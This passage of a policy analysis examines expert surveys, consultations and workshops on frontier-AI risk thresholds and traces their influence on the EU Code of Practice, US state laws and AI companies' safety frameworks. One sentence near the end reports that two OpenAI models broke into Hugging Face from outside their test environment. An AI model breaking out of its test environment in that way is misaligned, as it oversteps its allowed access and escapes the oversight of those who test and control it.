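Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most frequent author. He co-wrote Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds, led both the 2023 survey and the OECD survey, and co-wrote the Oxford memo. He also reviewed the paper by Uuk and colleagues, who include Noemi Dreksler, his co-author on the 2023 survey. Risto Uuk attended at least one of the Berkeley meetings, as did Toni Lorente, who co-wrote the Oxford memo with Schuett.

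Some people took part in several of the exercises. Lennart Heim co-wrote the 2023 survey and took part in the OECD survey, the OECD consultation and the survey of 27 measures. Stephen Casper answered the OECD survey and the survey of 27 measures, and co-wrote both the Oxford memo and the Delphi paper.

The table below shows how many people on each published list also appear in another of these exercises, as an author, a participant or someone thanked for help. The OECD survey and consultation count as one exercise.

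| List | People named | Also in another exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors of the Oxford memo | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Participants in the Berkeley meetings | 32 | 11 (34%) |
| Respondents to the survey of 27 measures | 57 | 13 (23%) |
| Respondents to the OECD survey | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| Delphi co-authors outside the core team | 183 | 17 (9%) |

These figures are minimums, because most of the OECD survey's respondents and a quarter of Uuk's stayed anonymous. Of the 13 Oxford authors, three had only helped with or commented on the OECD paper. The Delphi study has the lowest share of overlapping names, although four of the five Berkeley authors co-wrote *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But the Delphi study can't confirm the other exercises' conclusions about thresholds, because its organisers didn't ask about them.

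The known repeat respondents can hardly have changed the OECD survey's averages. About 127 people rated the statement that panels of stakeholders should set thresholds, and the mean was 1.08. Even if all nine people in the table had strongly agreed, leaving them out would only lower the mean to

(127 × 1.08 − 9 × 2) / (127 − 9) ≈ 1.01.

Shared designers matter more than shared respondents, because a designer chooses the definitions and the options for everybody who answers.

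Some institutions were also involved in more than one exercise. The OECD ran its survey and consultation, co-organised the Paris session *Thresholds for Frontier AI* and partnered with The Future Society on the London conference.

### The same texts

The OECD questionnaire defined five threshold terms, and Schuett and colleagues cite a paper by Koessler and colleagues for four of them, including "threshold" itself. Participants in the OECD consultation recommended that paper most often (eleven times), followed by Heim and Koessler's paper on compute. Partners in the OECD project had drafted both papers, and Heim was a participant, so these recommendations are weak evidence that outsiders had found the papers independently.

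A shared definition limits what people can agree on, even if it doesn't force them to agree. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk, capability and compute thresholds and give each a different role. The OECD's respondents then agreed that there should be different thresholds with different roles (M = 1.13). They might have preferred another scheme if they had started without one.

The 2023 survey similarly influenced its successor, in which Uuk and colleagues cite it as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. Experts in both surveys rated third-party audits highly when asked about them, for instance, but this doesn't show that each group thought of the idea independently.

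The measure on intolerable risk thresholds has a more circular history. One of its sources is a 2023 guide to AI risk management by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, including three of the five people who later wrote the Berkeley report. Another is a paper led by Joe O'Brien. Barrett and O'Brien both answered Uuk's survey and attended Berkeley meetings. The Berkeley report then cited the survey's results as expert support for thresholds. Those results add the opinions of more than 70 other people, but the Berkeley researchers were partly citing support for an idea they had helped put on the list.

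Agreement about which risks count has similar origins. Raman and colleagues note that their eight categories also feature in most policies from AI developers and governments. Uuk and colleagues took their four risks from the EU AI Act. Peter Slattery, a core author of the Delphi study, and colleagues had compiled its list of 24 risks from 74 existing frameworks. A danger absent from all the earlier documents would probably be absent from these exercises too.

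Most of the exercises also happened at about the same time. Uuk's survey took place in August 2024, the OECD survey in September and October, and the Berkeley meetings in November and December. Participants had the same recent commitments from the Seoul summit in mind and knew the same generation of models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

### How much five agreeing panels prove

Suppose that five panels answer a yes-or-no question of fact, such as whether a certain test can detect a dangerous capability. Each panel is right 70% of the time, and before hearing from them you think either answer equally likely. All five then give the same answer. How confident you should be depends on how they reached it:

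| How the panels reach their answers | All five right | All five wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each judges separately | 16.8% | 0.2% | 99% |
| All repeat one shared answer | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Half the time they share an answer, half the time they judge separately | 43.4% | 15.1% | 74% |

In the second row, the four extra panels add nothing. In the third row, even sharing an answer only half the time removes most of the benefit of having five panels. Separate panels rarely all agree by chance, so about 85% of the unanimous answers in that row come from the shared source.

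The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often experts on AI risk make the same mistakes. But the example suggests that moderate overlap between panels can greatly weaken their combined evidence, especially when they rely on the same few papers.

How much risk to accept is a value judgement, so panels can't be right or wrong about it in the way they can about a factual question. Five panels from one network would mainly give a better estimate of what that network prefers. A sixth would improve the estimate slightly, but it wouldn't show what anyone else prefers.

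### A small field

Some overlap in participants is unavoidable because few people understand both frontier models and risk management. An organiser who excluded everybody from earlier exercises would lose many of the best-informed candidates. The same person can also support different conclusions in different projects. Schuett, for example, co-wrote both the paper recommending that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and the memo that ranked capability-based tiers last.

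The OECD survey also reached well beyond this network. Most invitees came from the OECD's own pool of experts. Those who gave their names include officials from Colombia's planning department and from ministries in Estonia and Greece, a member of the UK House of Lords, and representatives of the trade union and business bodies that advise the OECD. Respondents were also more supportive of using risk thresholds directly in release decisions than of using them to set capability thresholds, which differs from the position of the paper that the definitions came from.

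This makes the OECD survey the best single piece of evidence among the exercises. Its respondents firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone, and this is unlikely to be the view of only a few AI safety researchers. The Berkeley and Oxford recommendations add arguments for the same view, but very little evidence about how many people hold it.

### Who is missing

Private-sector respondents made up about a fifth of the OECD sample and 7.9% of Uuk's. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, nearly half of respondents worked at AI labs.

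A larger share of private-sector respondents could have changed the OECD survey's result on compute. They leaned slightly against using compute to flag models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other respondents were in favour (0.79). If each group had made up half of the sample, the mean would have been about 0.31 instead of 0.68. Schuett and colleagues describe a score of 0.31 on another statement as no strong opinion.

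The rejection of thresholds set by companies alone depends much less on the mix of respondents. The statement's mean score was −1.43, and it wasn't among the five on which the private sector clearly differed. Even if private-sector respondents had been neutral on average, a sample with equal numbers from both groups would still have averaged about −0.9.

Few of Uuk's respondents called any of the 27 measures technically infeasible, but the absence of industry respondents weakens this finding. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical perspectives on implementation. An engineer who has tried to stop a large training run or withdraw a model could know of obstacles that an academic wouldn't, although the engineer's employer would also have an interest in the answer.

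People from outside North America and Europe are scarce in all three large samples with location data. They made up 21% of the Delphi panel. About 88% of Uuk's respondents lived in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom, and two-thirds of the OECD's lived in four Western countries. The OECD's respondents agreed that different countries should set thresholds in similar ways (1.14), but most of them lived in countries whose governments already work closely together.

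A wider sample could change the level of a threshold considerably. A country with few doctors might accept more risk from a model that gives good medical advice. Another might accept less because it has no power over the foreign company that built the model. Neither situation gives a country much reason to oppose outside verification, so a wider sample would probably still support it.

Input from risk specialists in other industries could change the findings on numerical limits. The OECD's respondents gave only modest support to borrowing thresholds from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Schuett and colleagues don't report whether any of them had worked with such limits. The Paris session included speakers from nuclear and aerospace, and Caputo and colleagues call for more work with risk managers from other sectors.

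It isn't obvious whether these specialists would support numerical limits. A nuclear engineer might want to start discussing limits early, as her industry did, while an aviation regulator might consider AI companies' risk estimates too unreliable for a numerical limit. Either could also explain how to justify a particular number to the people exposed to the risk, which few participants in these exercises have probably had to do.

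## What the exercises changed in law and company policy

There is little evidence that any of these exercises changed a law or a company's policy. They are most likely to have influenced the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, because some of the people who led its drafting had taken part in the exercises or written papers that the organisers used. Even under the code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

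### Four tests of influence

Policies and exercises often contain the same ideas, so it helps to have some tests for whether one influenced the other:

- The exercise came before the policy.
- The policy cites the exercise.
- The policy's content or wording matches the exercise's results.
- The drafters say that they used it.

An exercise's influence on a law or policy is traceable if the exercise came first and the drafters cite it or say they used it. If an earlier exercise's results match the policy but nobody mentions the exercise, its influence is only plausible, though more plausible if the same person worked on both.

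A match is weak evidence when the idea is popular. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a survey influenced a certain policy. If it did, the policy is sure to include the survey's main recommendation, outside audits. But so many people recommend audits that 80% of policies would include them anyway. Once you find audits in the policy, the chance that the survey influenced it is

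0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%,

which is hardly more than before. If the recommendation were so unusual that only 1% of policies would otherwise include it, the same calculation would give 96%.

The OECD survey can't have influenced the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, nine months before the survey began. The OECD's experts gave some support to using training compute to flag models for closer scrutiny, which is roughly what the threshold does, but they may well have had the AI Act in mind when they answered.

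Policies can also influence the exercises. The Berkeley researchers tied their 25-point cut-off to a level that Anthropic already used in its tests. In the June 2025 Oxford memo on risk tiers, Caputo and colleagues mention that a draft of the EU's code already called for such tiers.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. A code of practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened a consultation on the code on 30 July 2024, four days after the OECD opened its own consultation. The AI Office received almost 430 submissions, while the OECD had 45 participants, presumably because people expected the code to have consequences.

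Independent experts appointed by the Commission then wrote several drafts. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they describe collecting comments through an online survey and workshops with AI companies. One draft asked companies to separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers of risk, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), came out on 10 July 2025. Under its chapter on safety, a company has to do the following for each systemic risk:

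1. Estimate the probability and severity of harm. The company can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.
2. Define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached.
3. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this is adequate.
4. Compare the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
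5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

Despite their name, these tiers are separated mainly by capability thresholds, and a company may add estimates of risk but doesn't have to. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, lists four kinds of risk that the Code names: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company has to use tiers for these risks, but it can choose a different criterion for others if tiers aren't suitable. The Code doesn't set the level of any tier.

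This resembles Koessler and colleagues' proposal that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to inform them. Markus Anderljung, one of that paper's three authors, was a vice-chair for the safety chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in both the OECD's survey and its consultation, chaired one of the chapter's three working groups.

The surveys were also early enough to have had some influence on the Code. The OECD finished its survey in October 2024, a month before the first draft. Schuett and colleagues did not publish the results until August 2025, after the final version, but they had presented preliminary results to an OECD group in November 2024. Uuk and colleagues published their survey of 27 safety measures in December 2024, in time for the third draft, and recommended that regulation require independent oversight and robust reporting. The Code includes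 both, but the AI Act already required companies to report serious incidents.

However, the two may match simply because the drafters adopted companies' existing practice of using capability thresholds. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, complains in its analysis, *GPAI Code of Practice*, that the final decisions relied heavily on what companies were already doing.

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters credit feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, but they mention no survey or workshop on thresholds. The Code's measures on acceptable risk don't cite one either. It is plausible that the exercises influenced the type of threshold in the Code, but nobody can trace that influence, and Koessler and colleagues' paper may have mattered more than any of the surveys.

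### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, each company has to set its own tiers in advance, but it can revise its framework later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right that a company can't adjust its tolerance for risk when it wants to release a model. The company has to record how and why it revised the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so the regulator would at least see a change that seemed made to suit a release.

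Two companies can also set their tiers at very different levels. Suppose both use a test in which novices complete 10% of a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI and 30% with either company's new model. Company A treats anything above 25% as unacceptable, while company B sets the limit at 50%. If the AI Office accepts both companies' reasons, A has to hold back its model or add safeguards, while B can release an equally dangerous one.

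Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare older industries: nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They find that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to prove that they meet it. The United States accepts a one in 10,000 chance of damage to a reactor's core per reactor-year, while France accepts only one in 100,000. But all nuclear operators within a country have to follow the same rules, whereas under the Code two companies in the same country can have different limits.

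ALLAI calls the result "a dangerous sliding scale". The best defence of the Code is probably that regulators don't yet know enough to choose a common level, and that they will learn a lot from comparing the companies' reasons. This is a good argument for starting with company tiers, but a weaker one for keeping them once the AI Office has seen several companies' frameworks.

The OECD's experts had rejected thresholds set by companies alone and were neutral on letting companies choose within outer bounds set by governments. The Code falls between these two options, because the AI Office can challenge a company's choice but the Code sets no outer bounds.

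The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but a company can explain in words how it gets from a tier to a decision. Some descriptions make the Code sound stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the Code, paraphrases this part as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

The Code allows some use of exercises like the ones in earlier sections. A company can use expert panels and public surveys as evidence about a risk, and surveys to estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It also has to disclose whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decisions to proceed, but it doesn't have to give them any. The Code doesn't require a company to ask the public how much risk is acceptable. There is no sign that the exercises influenced the Code on who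 should decide.

### What changed in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

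The OECD's experts wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (M = 1.46). The Commission can now enforce the duty to have thresholds and follow them, whereas the promises made at Seoul were voluntary. But as Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies still largely decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose that these are decisions they made.

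Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing them. Outsiders could then see that company B in the example above tolerates a score twice as high as company A does. Company B could keep its limit but would have to defend it in public.

The new powers also depend on the AI Office hearing about problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

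The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who inside a company should oversee, own and monitor systemic risks, and who should provide assurance that the company is managing them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining tests of dangerous capabilities with tests of how safely a model behaves. Both address how to manage or measure risk, but neither addresses how much risk is acceptable.

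The AI Office also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A workshop like this is much more likely to affect policy than most of the exercises in earlier sections, because the body that enforces the rules chose the question.

### A number that changed after a consultation

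The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are a rare case of a threshold changing after public consultation. In April 2025 the Commission proposed presuming that a model that generates text or images is general-purpose, and so subject to the AI Act's basic duties, if its training took more than 10²² operations. It took comments for a month, then raised the threshold to 10²³ in the final guidelines that July, which leaves out many smaller models.

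The comments plausibly caused the change. Participants had a specific number to object to, and companies with models between the two levels had a strong reason to object. The OECD gave its participants no such number, and there is no sign that its survey or consultation influenced the guidelines.

The separate threshold for systemic risk remained at 10²⁵ operations. In their statement, the Code's drafters warned that it might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the safety chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They suggested that the Commission update the threshold or also consider capabilities. Participants in the OECD consultation had also warned that compute thresholds become outdated, but the drafters based their argument on estimates of the number of models and didn't mention the consultation.

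### What followed Seoul

In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by the Paris summit of February 2025. That summit's main declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held a session on thresholds there, which mostly produced questions. In *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the organisers ask how to measure each type of threshold, how experts from inside and outside AI could reach consensus, and what should happen after a breach. They write that the discussions, held nine months after the ministers announced their plan, "started this urgent process".

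The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, didn't produce shared thresholds either. The title of CeSIA's newsletter the following week referred to "zero constraints for AI" (translated).

Companies kept their side of the Seoul agreement somewhat better than governments did, and twelve had published safety policies by March 2025. Each company could do this without anyone else's consent, but governments, probably including some with very different stakes in the AI industry, would have had to agree on how much risk to accept. They never adopted a shared threshold, so this process produced no government policy that the exercises could have influenced.

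### American laws and bills

American state laws contain numbers only for the severity of harm. The table shows how three of them define the disasters they are meant to prevent.

| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" |
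| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |

Each law specifies the severity of a harm but not its probability, and a risk threshold needs both. Suppose a company estimates that its new model has a 0.1% yearly chance of helping someone kill 60 people. That harm is severe enough to count under SB 53, but the company and the state could disagree about whether a 0.1% chance is "material".

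SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. It lets them choose those thresholds and doesn't forbid them to release models above a certain level of risk. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed was stricter and would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

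None of the exercises proposed 50 or 100 deaths as a limit, so they are unlikely to be the source of these figures. SB 1047 had also used a sum of money to define a critical harm before the OECD sent out its survey. New York's figures are almost the same as those in xAI's policy, but the numbers are round enough that this could easily be a coincidence.

Expert advice had a traceable influence on SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of researchers for a report on how to govern frontier AI, and the opening section of SB 53 credits the group's principles. These researchers had an advantage over the OECD's experts because the governor who would have to sign the law had asked for their advice. The exercises in earlier sections had no apparent influence on the state laws.

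The White House Accord of September 2026 concerns checks on companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to Transformer, three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow. None is law yet. The OECD's experts would probably welcome outside auditors and government enforcement, but both ideas are so popular that their adoption or proposal isn't evidence of the experts' influence.

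### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set out the companies' reasons in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Much like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum argues that companies can already test for capabilities, while estimates of risk are unreliable. The Forum's staff think the estimates are unreliable partly because AI may fail in unfamiliar ways and its effects depend on how people and institutions respond.

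The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation safety mostly deals with unintended failures, whereas AI companies worry a lot about deliberate misuse. This is a good reason to distrust probabilities borrowed from aviation. Unlike a worn part, an attacker looks for weaknesses and tries another method when one fails, so past failure rates are a weaker guide to the future.

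The Forum cites Koessler and colleagues for the definition of risk thresholds and a general account of their purpose, so the paper's influence on the industry's argument can be traced. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted capability thresholds before the paper appeared. The Forum cites none of the surveys in either document.

The Forum describes two thresholds. When a model reaches the first, a capability threshold, the company examines it more closely and adds safeguards. The second sets how much risk the company will accept, and the company then uses it to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

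The second threshold is much vaguer than the first. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. So a company can have a precise test for whether a model could help build a weapon, but no precise limit on the risk that remains after safeguards.

The Forum accepts that companies can't decide by themselves which risks and benefits are acceptable. Its staff write that the final decision requires public discussion, input from many groups and suitable institutions. The OECD's experts wanted something similar, but the Forum doesn't explain how the result of such a discussion would bind its members.

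It also notes that companies have no standard definition of severe harm, though their frameworks tend to focus on harm to many people or damage of tens of billions of dollars. California's $1 billion threshold is at least ten times lower, so a company could have to give the state an account of a risk it considers too small for its own framework.

### Outside checks and disclosure

The companies' 2025 frameworks provided for only part of the outside verification that the OECD's experts wanted. Anthropic planned a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, which is not the same as checking its test results. OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators, where feasible, if it judged that a release needed deeper testing.

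Companies that signed the Code generally have to give independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Models that are about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, are exempt. This exemption could become a loophole if companies interpret it generously.

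In July 2026, OpenAI described how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Approaching enforcement probably motivated this more than any survey did.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Participants in the 2023 workshop on lab practices had named competition law as an obstacle to such coordination. He may have reached the idea independently, because anyone who tried to organise a joint pause would soon run into the same problem.

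Schuett and colleagues report that most participants wanted a company to announce any breach publicly and inform key stakeholders. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to tell a US government body when a model needed stronger protection. In its framework, Google said it aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Neither statement committed the company to announcing every breach.

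Under the Code, the AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, including at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "as necessary", according to the commitments reproduced in *Code of Practice* by Zacherl (2025), one of the Code's vice-chairs. Companies have thus come much closer to what the experts wanted on informing a regulator than on informing the public.

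### Promises to pause

The experts only moderately supported a pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. As written, the Code is at least as strict, since a company may continue developing a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes this as a "go/no-go" decision, though the company applies its own criteria.

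The companies' frameworks contained more exceptions. The table, based on the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 account, shows how three of them treated the possibility that competitors would be less careful.

| Company | When it might relax its safeguards | What it promised in that case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Another company has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection | Confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor |
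| Google | Other companies don't adopt similar protocols, or its model is no more capable than widely available ones that haven't caused severe harm | No specific promise listed |
| Anthropic | Another developer has passed or will soon pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Stay more cautious than that developer and call for regulation |

A company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone much safer, but exceptions based on what competitors do also let one careless company lower the standard for the others. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both have safeguards that stop 99% of misuse attempts, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic could each reduce theirs to 60% and still be more careful than the competitor. OpenAI would also have to show that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, which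 makes its exception harder to use.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with one that no longer commits it to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fall behind. This change moved the company away from what the experts wanted.

The 2023 survey of lab practices is the exercise most likely to have influenced the companies' frameworks. Anthropic published its first policy a few months later, in September 2023, and included both tests for dangerous capabilities and a commitment to pause. Many of the survey's respondents worked at labs and could easily have brought these ideas to their companies. But some of them may have been describing plans that their companies were already making, in which case the companies influenced the survey's results.

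The OECD survey results appeared in August 2025, too late to affect the framework versions that OpenAI released in April and Anthropic released in May. Google's version followed in September, but there is no sign that the survey influenced it.
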